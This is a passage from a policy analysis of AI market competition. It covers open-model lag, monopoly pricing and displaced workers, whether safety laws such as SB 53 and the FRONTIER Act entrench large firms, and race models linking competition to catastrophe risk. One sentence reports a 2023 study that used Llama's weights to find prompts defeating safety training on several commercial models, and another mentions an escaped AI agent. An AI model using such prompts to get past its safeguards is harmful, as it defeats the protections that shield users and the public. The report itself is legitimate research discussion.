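But customers may care most about the newest models. Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A company that is always three months ahead gets a new temporary monopoly each time the last one ends, and over several years these can be worth as much as a lasting monopoly. Three months is also a long time at the current pace. In late October, Kimi was three points behind the leader on the index Willison cited. By early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary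 U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on what appears to be the same index.

However short the lag, a free model still needs hardware, as Widder, Whittaker and West pointed out. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Storing them takes about 1.5 terabytes even at four bits each, far more than a laptop's memory. The leading open models also come from companies tied to the cloud industry. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, has invested in Moonshot, and Ergo comes from the largest cloud company in the world. Both cloud companies can profit from a free model by selling the compute it needs.

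The supply of free models also depends on their developers' interests. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it earns its money from advertising, and partly because its early models weren't good enough to sell. A company that catches up with the leaders no longer has the second reason and may decide to charge. If the best open-weight developers did so, the lag between open and closed models could grow quickly without any change in the technology.

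### What monopoly prices would do to displaced workers

Athey and Scott Morton, who have both served as chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division, connect monopoly with harm to workers more precisely than the AI Now Institute and Open Markets do. They argue that workers who lose their jobs to AI can be harmed again if a monopolist sells the AI.

Their model describes a small country that buys AI from a foreign monopolist. Companies in one sector can use AI, and those that adopt it no longer need less-skilled workers. These workers move to another sector, such as care work, and push wages down there. The monopolist can charge companies an access fee to use AI at all and a usage fee for each unit they produce with it.

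In a standard model, a higher price for a machine helps the workers it replaces, because employers buy fewer machines and hire more people. Athey and Scott Morton assume instead that a company adopts AI either completely or not at all, so raising the fee for AI brings back no jobs until the fee reaches a certain level.

Suppose a company pays a translator $100 for a job that AI can do at a cost of $5. If several suppliers compete, the price of AI falls towards $5 and translations become cheap. A monopolist could charge nearly $100. But once many translators are out of work, the company could hire one for $80, so the monopolist has to charge slightly less than that. Translators now earn a fifth less, and customers get little of the benefit. If the monopolist had been charging $60 and raised its fee to $70, no translator would get a job back, because AI would still be cheaper. Translators would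 earn less and also pay more for whatever companies produce with AI, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm".

The access fee works differently, by reducing the number of companies that can afford to operate. In the model that number is

N = αY / (σ(F + φ)),

where Y is national income, α is the share of it that people spend on the sector's products, σ measures how readily they switch between those products, F is the domestic cost of entering the market and φ is the access fee. If the access fee is a quarter of the domestic cost, the number of companies falls by 20%, and further if national income falls as well. Customers have fewer products to choose from. A government that caps only one of the two fees achieves little, because the monopolist can raise the other, so Athey and Scott Morton recommend regulating both and helping displaced workers become productive elsewhere.

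The result depends on the assumption that adoption is all or nothing. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) concluded that a socially minded AI company worried about job disruption should charge more than the profit-maximising price in the short run, especially if its AI might replace low-paid workers. If companies adopt AI gradually, a higher price slows them down and gives workers time to adjust. Restrepo is an economics adviser to Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in arguments for higher prices, but the paper also found that a company concerned with general welfare should charge less.

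Athey and Scott Morton also assume that the monopolist's profits leave the country. This assumption fits the United States less well than the many countries that import AI, although profits that go to a small group of American shareholders may do little for displaced American workers. More importantly, no company has a monopoly on AI models yet. Kimi sells for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, so a developer that charged nearly as much as a human worker costs would lose many of its customers. Competition therefore protects workers from the second harm in the model but not the first, because cheap AI would still replace the translators.

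### Telling a passing lead from a lasting one

The evidence of lasting power is strongest in chips and chip manufacture, where a rival needs years, a new set of software tools or a new factory. In cloud computing, the three largest companies could change order before any of them is displaced. Google is gaining on Amazon, but together the three have lost only one percentage point of market share in a year, and their investments in model developers give them part of whatever those developers earn.

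The market for frontier models is competitive for now. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as proof that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. Spending enough has since become harder, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX. A new company can still reach the frontier, but it may need a rich owner or a cloud company to stay there. In consumer products, companies that already have users hold the advantage, regardless of which developer has the best model.

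Better data could settle some of this. What each developer earns from its models after paying for the compute to run them would be more informative than its annual market share, because a company can keep its share by losing money or lose some of it while its profits rise. It would also help to know whether that margin lasts when a rival releases something better. If Anthropic could keep charging twice Moonshot's price after losing its lead in quality, customers would be staying for some other reason, such as the cost of switching. Similarly, Nvidia's profit margin should fall if Google's and Amazon's chips are real alternatives.

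Regulators could also ask how many business customers use more than one developer's models, and how many have moved work from one to another. The contracts between cloud companies and developers would show whether the developer may buy compute elsewhere and what happens if it does. Someone would also need to measure the gap between the best models developers use internally and the best ones they sell. If that gap is growing, and the internal models are speeding up research, a lead that looks like three months to outsiders could already be too large for rivals to close.

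## Whether safety rules entrench the largest firms

A safety rule entrenches large firms when it is a greater burden on their challengers than on them. How likely that is depends on what the rule requires and who must follow it, and AI laws differ widely on both.

### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

Much of the cost of compliance hardly changes with the size of the company. Writing a safety plan takes about as much work for a model with ten thousand users as for one with a billion. Suppose a rule costs every developer $10 million a year, the pay of 25 specialists at $400,000 each. A developer with revenue of $50 million would spend 20% of it on compliance, which could wipe out its profit, while one with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.2%.

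If lawmakers exempt companies with revenue below $500 million, the smaller developer pays nothing and the larger one still pays 0.2%, so the rule now slightly favours the challenger. But a company that crosses the threshold has to pay the whole $10 million at once. Suppose a developer with revenue just under $500 million could sell another $20 million of services and keep 30% of that as profit. It would gain $6 million but incur $10 million in costs, so it would do better to turn the customer away. Crossing the threshold raises profit only if revenue exceeds about $533 million.

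A developer whose revenue doubles every year would cover that stretch in about five weeks, and its investors would be unlikely to give up such growth to save $10 million. Slower-growing companies have a stronger incentive to stay small. Lawmakers can weaken this incentive by phasing in duties as revenue rises.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of size. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would be exempt, even if it were training one of the world's most capable models. Anthropic's proposed framework avoids this by also covering developers that spend enough on research.

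Many laws include a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which already excludes most start-ups. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. Spending $10 million on compliance would add 7% to the cost of the run. For a company that spends $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier, it would add only 0.1% to annual spending, far too little to determine how many such companies survive. The burden would be much heavier for a start-up that spends a few hundred thousand dollars adapting someone else's model, if the rule applied to it.

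### Delay, discretion and other advantages

Delaying a release can cost a company more than the paperwork of compliance. David Sacks warned that an AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", as Kahn reported. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and can't release its only product for three months loses $60 million, six times the compliance cost in the example above. Google can rely on revenue from its other products while it waits. But if only the most capable models have to wait, the delay helps the companies behind them. Raschka put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best closed ones, so a three-month wait for the leaders could let it catch up.

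When officials decide case by case who may release a model, large companies have an advantage because they can afford to employ former officials and meet regulators every week. But the government doesn't always favour the market leader. The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models the day after Amodei published his proposal for government testing, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Case-by-case decisions protect whichever company the government prefers, which may change after an election.

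Liability can favor either small or large firms. A start-up with $50 million can't lose more than that in court, so the threat of a huge judgment worries it less than it worries Microsoft. But customers know this, so a hospital that might have to answer for a faulty model will prefer a supplier that can cover the damages. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its AI assistants against copyright suits, a promise few start-ups could match.

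Some duties sound neutral but are much harder for developers of open-weight models to meet. A law that required every developer to watch for misuse and withdraw faulty versions would amount to a ban on open release, because nobody can recall published weights.

Incumbents may write the standards. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to explain how they follow "industry-consensus best practices", and the legislature noted that the major developers already had safety frameworks. Making their existing practice law adds little to their costs. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites research finding that the European Union's AI Act leaves much of its detail to standards bodies that AI vendors influence. For instance, a standard that assumes a developer can see every conversation would shut out open-weight developers, even if nobody intended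 that.

### Evidence from privacy law and medical devices

AI safety laws are new, so the best measurements come from other fields. The EU began enforcing its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on 25 May 2018. The law limits how companies collect and share personal data and sets fines of up to 4% of global revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor counts. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites, using software that made them appear to be in France, and recorded each site's suppliers. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Google and Facebook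 gained most in relative terms.

Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, where concentration rose 25.3% in the first week and was still 6.3% above its starting level in December. Johnson and colleagues trust the short-run figures more, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and some of the rebound may only have continued that trend.

The harm to competition from such rules may not always be brief. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old suppliers once they saw no penalties. The effect lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, so a law with stricter enforcement might have reduced competition for longer.

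Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found larger changes. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so losing them did little harm. The drop in new apps mattered more, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that the long-run benefit to users fell by about a third.

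These studies are a poor guide to how safety rules affect frontier developers. The GDPR applies to millions of organisations, while only a few dozen companies at most can train a model with 10^26 operations. An app developer may abandon a hobby project over a few thousand dollars of legal work, but a company that has just spent $139 million on training will not. The studies are more relevant to businesses that build products on AI models. If these businesses carried the legal risk, they might choose OpenAI or Google over a newcomer, even an exempt one, for the same reason that websites kept the biggest suppliers.

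Medical devices are closer to AI licensing, because a company must get permission before it sells a high-risk device. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took 7.2 months (34%) longer to approve the first device of a new kind than later ones. Stern estimated the cost of that delay at about 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were less likely to be the first to market with a new kind of device. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, but approvals became faster once the FDA published objective guidelines for that kind of device.

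*Regulating the Innovators* (Parker Rogers, 2022) compares types of medical device that the FDA moved into a less strict regulatory class with similar types that it did not. More firms entered the deregulated markets, prices of procedures using the devices fell, and innovation increased most among small and inexperienced firms. Serious injuries and deaths did not measurably increase.

Stern's result implies that an AI regulator could reduce the harm to small firms by publishing its tests in advance. This is harder for AI than for heart valves, since nobody yet agrees on how to test for loss of control. Rogers shows that approval rules can keep firms out for years without making anyone measurably safer. But the FDA presumably chose to deregulate devices it had come to understand well, so his finding on safety is weak evidence about the most dangerous AI models. Unlike a bad device, which harms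 the patients who receive it, a model that helped someone make a pathogen could harm people who had never used AI.

### Which developers the AI laws cover

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the laws and proposals that followed all focus on large models, but they differ on which ones they cover. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 and introduced a narrower bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

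| Law or proposal | Who must comply | Main duties and maximum penalties | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Developers that spend over $100 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and some that adapt one | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit; penalties tied to training cost | No exemption, but no duty to shut down copies outside the developer's control |
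| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Reports for all; safety framework for large developers; $1 million per violation | No exemption |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours; $3 million for repeat violations | No general exemption |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties normally above 10^25 operations | Documentation for all; testing, security and incident reports for the largest models; 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Free open models escape some documentation, but not if they pose systemic risk |
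| Great American AI Act (2026 draft) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue, with heavier duties above $500 million | Much as in SB 53, plus outside assessment every six months; $1 million a day | No exemption in the main definitions |
| FRONTIER Act (2026 bill) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with two heavier tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Framework and yearly audit in the middle tier; licensed assessors in the top tier | Releasing weights can require a new risk assessment |

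The American laws and proposals spare small companies more than the EU does. The EU has no revenue exemption for general-purpose models, and, as CSIS noted, it can put a smaller model under the stricter rules if officials think it poses a systemic risk. Neither approach is plainly better. A small company can make a dangerous model, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when he thought smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Critics had warned that the bill would crush start-ups.

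Unlike the state laws, the federal draft would entirely exempt companies with revenue below $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also block states from regulating AI model development for three years. This would remove at least one burden on small developers, because California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size, including start-ups and volunteers, to publish a summary of their training data. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), Trahan's staff wrote that the draft would override that law and exempt open-source developers from transparency reporting. But the draft's main tests are compute and revenue, so a company as big as Meta would have to report even if it gave its models away.

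The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closest to phasing duties in. A developer enters the middle tier if, over the previous three years, it earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Only developers in that tier need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether they have reduced catastrophic risk enough. Because each tier requires both revenue and spending, a well-funded laboratory without a product would escape the heavier duties.

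Officials could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. That would reassure start-ups who fear that rules for the largest firms will later extend to them. But if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, officials would have to ask Congress to lower the thresholds, and Congress has been slow. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

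### Whether SB 53 exempts smaller developers

In his August reply to Gavin Baker, Amodei wrote that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost, and gave $500 million as the figure for SB 53. But the enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses that figure only to define a "large frontier developer". Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and has some duties, even if it has no revenue.

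When a smaller frontier developer releases a model, it must publish a short report giving its website, contact details, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, and its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It may not mislead people about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also reads the reporting duty as covering all frontier developers.

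Amodei's claim is much more accurate about costs. Only large developers have to write and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that failed to publish its report would break the law but face no fine under this part of it. An employee could still sue it over retaliation. Publishing the report would probably take a few days, and a developer can include it in the technical description that companies normally release with a model.

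Amodei may have had an earlier version of SB 53 in mind. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* described a draft that would have applied only to large developers. His account of SB 1047 is more accurate, except that the bill's main threshold was training cost. A start-up that spent $100 million training a sufficiently large model would have had to comply however little it earned.

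Despite a common worry, SB 53 does not cover start-ups merely because they build on free models. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model, so somebody who downloads Kimi and spends $50,000 adapting it has no duties under the law. A large company cannot get under the law's revenue threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary, because the law adds up the revenue of companies under common control. Amazon's revenue would be added to Anthropic's only if Amazon's investment gave it control of Anthropic.

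Open-weight developers have the same duties under the law as other developers, and publishing weights counts as deploying a model. But the law doesn't require them to recall a model, and its security provisions cover only unreleased weights. A large open-weight developer could comply without changing how it releases models, provided its risk assessments were honest.

SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly to widen access to computing power, though this depends on state funding. The antimonopoly groups have long wanted something like it. The legislature also warned that smaller companies' models might one day need further regulation, so today's exemptions may not be permanent.

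### What companies' lobbying shows

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. If the bill had favoured the largest companies, one would expect them to have supported it. Anthropic was, in Amodei's word, "ambivalent", while Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said California should probably pass it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also opposed the bill, although few start-ups would have reached its threshold.

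Opposition from OpenAI and Google is fairly good evidence that they didn't expect SB 1047 to protect them. A company gains from a costly rule if the rule reduces competition enough to make up for the cost of complying. If compliance had cost OpenAI $10 million and removed a rival that took $100 million of its profit, OpenAI should have supported the bill. But OpenAI's opposition doesn't prove that the bill was harmless to competition. OpenAI may have preferred a weaker federal law or feared an expensive lawsuit, and a rule that hurts large companies can hurt small ones more.

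A company's support for safety rules is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic backed SB 53, which required it to do little that it wasn't already doing. The law could raise the costs of a large rival that took less care, but it gave Anthropic hardly any protection from start-ups. OpenAI asked Newsom to let developers satisfy California's rules by following federal or European ones. This would reduce duplication for everyone, but it would most help companies with more influence in Washington or Brussels than in Sacramento.

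Leading the Future, a campaign group with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. If these donors had expected the act to keep out competitors, they would probably have had little reason to oppose him.

Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected that the draft would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Overriding state laws could spare start-ups from following fifty sets of rules, but it could also help the largest firms, which would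 have only one legislature to lobby.

*Regulating Large Language Models* (Friedl and Nicholas 2024) describes a July 2023 meeting of 27 scholars and digital-rights advocates, at which several participants thought leading companies were using regulation to build barriers to entry. The meeting took place two months after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, and before companies had fought over a bill.

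*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives a different picture. It draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI unregulated, make the rules too weak, or emphasise some policy goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reach the agenda, and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information.

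Seventeen interviews can't show how often companies succeed, and the experts interviewed may be wrong. Their answers do fit what happened to SB 1047, and they partly support the AI Now Institute's complaint about attention to existential risk, because a company can capture policy by steering officials towards one problem and away from others. Under Stigler's theory of capture, industries seek rules that keep competitors out, but so far the largest AI companies have more often sought weaker rules, or one federal rule in place of many.

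Vipra and Korinek warned that a concentrated market encourages companies to lobby for rules that hinder entry and makes regulatory capture more likely. A rule that is fair when it passes may therefore become a barrier as the industry matures and fewer companies remain to argue about its details.

### Disclosure, testing and licensing

Disclosure rules are the safety rules least likely to entrench the largest firms. Complying with rules on the scale of SB 53's lower tier costs almost nothing compared with training a frontier model, and published information can help newcomers by showing customers how rival models differ. The weakness of disclosure rules is that a company can publish what they require and do little else about safety.

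Burnat and Davidson built a mathematical model with a company that sells an AI system, a customer that can monitor it and a regulator that can impose penalties only when there is evidence. The seller documents only what the rules require. In their example, the chance of harm is 60% if the seller does nothing to reduce it. When switching suppliers is hard and there are no independent audits, the seller reduces the chance only to 37%. Easier switching lowers the chance to 27%, and adding strong audits lowers it to zero. They chose the numbers for illustration, so only the direction of the changes is informative. It suggests that competition and safety policy can support each other, because a customer who can leave has more reason to check what it is buying.

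Testing costs more and takes longer, but it need not protect incumbents if it applies only to frontier models and officials work quickly. Their speed depends partly on funding, because requiring tests without paying for enough testers creates the queues that Sacks fears. Trahan's office said the draft act would authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had $15 million.

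The FRONTIER Act would bar an auditor from having a financial stake in the developer it audits. It would also require officials to set rules for revoking an assessor's licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the assessor had warned of the problem and proposed an adequate remedy. This would give assessors a reason to be strict, which the credit-rating agencies lacked before 2008. It might also make them wary of unfamiliar designs, which newcomers are more likely than Google to use.

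Licensing threatens competition most, and the medical-device studies suggest that it does the most harm to small firms and to the first product of a new kind. In AI, open-weight developers such as Moonshot would probably lose more than the ten-person start-ups that critics usually mention. If Moonshot could not get a licence to publish weights, Anthropic and OpenAI could raise their prices even if no American start-up needed a licence.

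A government could reduce these dangers by publishing its criteria, giving applicants a right of appeal and setting a deadline for each decision. It would also have to decide what happens when officials miss a deadline. Automatic approval may let a dangerous model through when the agency is overworked, but leaving the application pending will hurt a small developer far more than a large one.

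## Whether competition makes AI development safer

Safety rules can reduce competition among AI developers, but that competition can itself make AI less safe. If rivalry makes developers careless, a government that puts antitrust first accepts a higher risk of disaster in return for lower prices. If rivalry makes them more careful, reducing monopoly power also makes AI safer, which gives the antimonopoly groups another reason to put antitrust first.

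### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how a race can reduce safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

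Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But with n teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

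s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if μ is at least en. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

Information also makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ, that level is Δ/e, because at any higher level the second team would gain by dropping its precautions and overtaking it. For the same values of μ and e, the chance of disaster rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. In later models, some of them described in *Information Hazards in AI Races*, information can also help, because a team that learns it is far behind may give up.

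Adding teams can even reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut safety much, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If e is 0.5 and μ is 6, so that skill matters far more than cutting corners, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%. If μ is 1, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%.

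These results depend on the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, every precaution slows a team down, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. Real developers release one system after another, and a company that loses the lead can regain it within months. But the model also leaves out the danger that a careless developer in fourth place could cause a disaster, since it assumes that only the winner can.

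There is some evidence that people behave as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show what effect a third would have.

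### How much difference another lab makes

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the pace of development as a race between labs. The race begins when AI can do the work of a machine learning engineer and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but a slower lab is less likely to win the commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake.

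A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, π the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. With three labs, the threshold is 33 times as high as it would be under a rule that set one pace for all of them to maximise their joint payoff.

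| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% risk for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the model to it. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves. When he started from 25% instead, the common rule reduced the risk to 3.8%.

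If N is 1, the threshold falls to r, the same as under the common rule. A monopolist would therefore go as slowly as rivals bound by the rule. This is a strong argument for a rule if one is possible, since a rule makes the race safer without creating a monopoly. If no rule is possible, it is a strong argument for concentration.

Gan assumes that every new lab has its own compute, which may exaggerate the effect of an extra competitor. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. They also find that adding firms shifts the industry's resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. Consolidation can help in some of the situations they study, but so can limits on resources or a cautious public developer.

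### When the market rewards safety

The race models leave out customers, who often have good reason to prefer a safe product. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued that a profit-seeking company invests in safety if customers can recognize safe products and will pay more for them, if an accident would ruin its reputation, or if a court or regulator would make it pay for the damage.

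Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, yet they don't release untested drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces together keep safety from falling below an acceptable level.

They expected these forces to be weaker in AI. A hospital can't inspect a neural network for hidden faults, and even its developer may not understand them. No company could pay for a very large disaster, and many harms fall on people who never bought the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns about harm to outsiders and adds that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

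Being first isn't always an advantage, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. A later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can therefore lead companies to release models too late as well as too early. In the paper's model, two companies each decide whether to release a model now or test it first. If the two models are similar, each company can learn whether its own model is safe by watching the other's release. When private tests reveal little, each may wait for the other to take the risk. When private tests are good, companies learn less from a rival's release, and a large enough advantage from being first leads both to release too early.

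Similarity also makes a premature release more likely, because releasing first is most valuable if both products turn out to be safe. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe model before it does further harm. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but not for an open-weight model or an AI agent that has escaped.

### Safety spending along the supply chain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies more ordinary failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. One developer supplies a language model to several competing agencies. It first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit of service is

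c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the amount of safety data the developer uses, and k is the amount the agency adds. b is the cost of accidents that training can prevent, and a is the cost that remains however much the model is trained. Because ρ is less than 1, the developer's general data helps the agency less than the agency's own data does. A higher β means accidents fall faster as data accumulates.

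A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals, so competing agencies each invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But competition also reduces profits, which leaves each agency with less to gain from investing. If β is 1 and the agencies' services are moderately similar, then by Tsoy's formulas two agencies each want 15% more safety data than would be best for the industry's profit, and five agencies each want 53% more. Yet each agency wants 17% less data when there are five than when there are two.

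The developer has more reason to invest in safety when it has more customers, because one round of training protects them all. It may still invest too little, since the agencies keep part of the benefit. Adding competing developers barely changes this. If customers find it hard to switch, competition lowers the developers' fees but not their safety spending. The structure of the market for models, the antimonopoly groups' main concern, therefore has little effect on safety here.

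In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard changes nothing if companies would exceed it anyway. A higher standard increases safety without leading the developer to cut its own spending, but if it is too strict, the agencies may stop using AI or the developer may leave the market. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce standards perfectly, and he studies financial losses to businesses that use AI, leaving out the catastrophic harm Gan studies, which nobody could pay for. His results therefore don't contradict Gan's.

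### What monopoly does to safety

Vipra and Korinek saw safety risks in both competition and monopoly. They feared that rival developers would skimp on safety research, and noted that a few companies are easier to monitor than many. A monopolist also sells less than competing firms would, which limits the harm if the product is dangerous. But a monopolist has little reason to improve its product when customers can't leave, and it can use its profits to build more powerful models sooner.

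Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they worried that one flaw could disable many businesses that rely on the same model. An attacker who tampered with its training data, or a developer that cut off access, could do similar damage.

Whether having several models is safer depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If everyone relies on one model, there is a 2% chance that everything fails together. If three models with independent faults each serve a third of users, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.0008%, but the chance that at least one fails is 5.9%. Banks are better off with three models, because those using the other two can keep working while one is down. But three models are more dangerous than one if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, as with a model that helps someone release a pathogen.

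Competing developers' models can share the same weaknesses. Vipra and Korinek cite a 2023 study that used the published weights of Meta's Llama to find prompts that defeat a model's safety training. The same prompts also worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

Rivals can also find flaws in each other's models. A developer has the staff and compute to test a competitor's model, and gains customers if it finds a problem. A monopolist faces only outside critics, who may depend on it for access. But Vipra and Korinek warn that developers who evaluate one another could agree to be lenient. Rivals also can't easily test models that a company uses internally and hasn't released.

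A monopolist also takes as much care as it has reason to, which may not be enough. Choi and colleagues worked out when a monopolist would release a model at the right time for society. Let H be the total harm if the model is unsafe, L the part the company has to pay, B the benefit to customers if the model is safe, and P the company's profit. The timing is right when

(H − L)/L = B/P.

If customers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, the company gets a quarter of the total benefit and should pay for a quarter of the harm. Paying for all of the harm would make it too cautious. A company worth $1 trillion could not pay for even a quarter of a $10 trillion disaster, so under this formula it would release its AI too early even without a competitor.

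### What happened in other industries

The clearest measurements come from car exhaust tests. New York State licenses private garages to carry out the tests and fixes the price. Garages can still compete by passing cars that ought to fail, which pleases the driver and may bring in years of repair work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 sites from 2007 to 2010.

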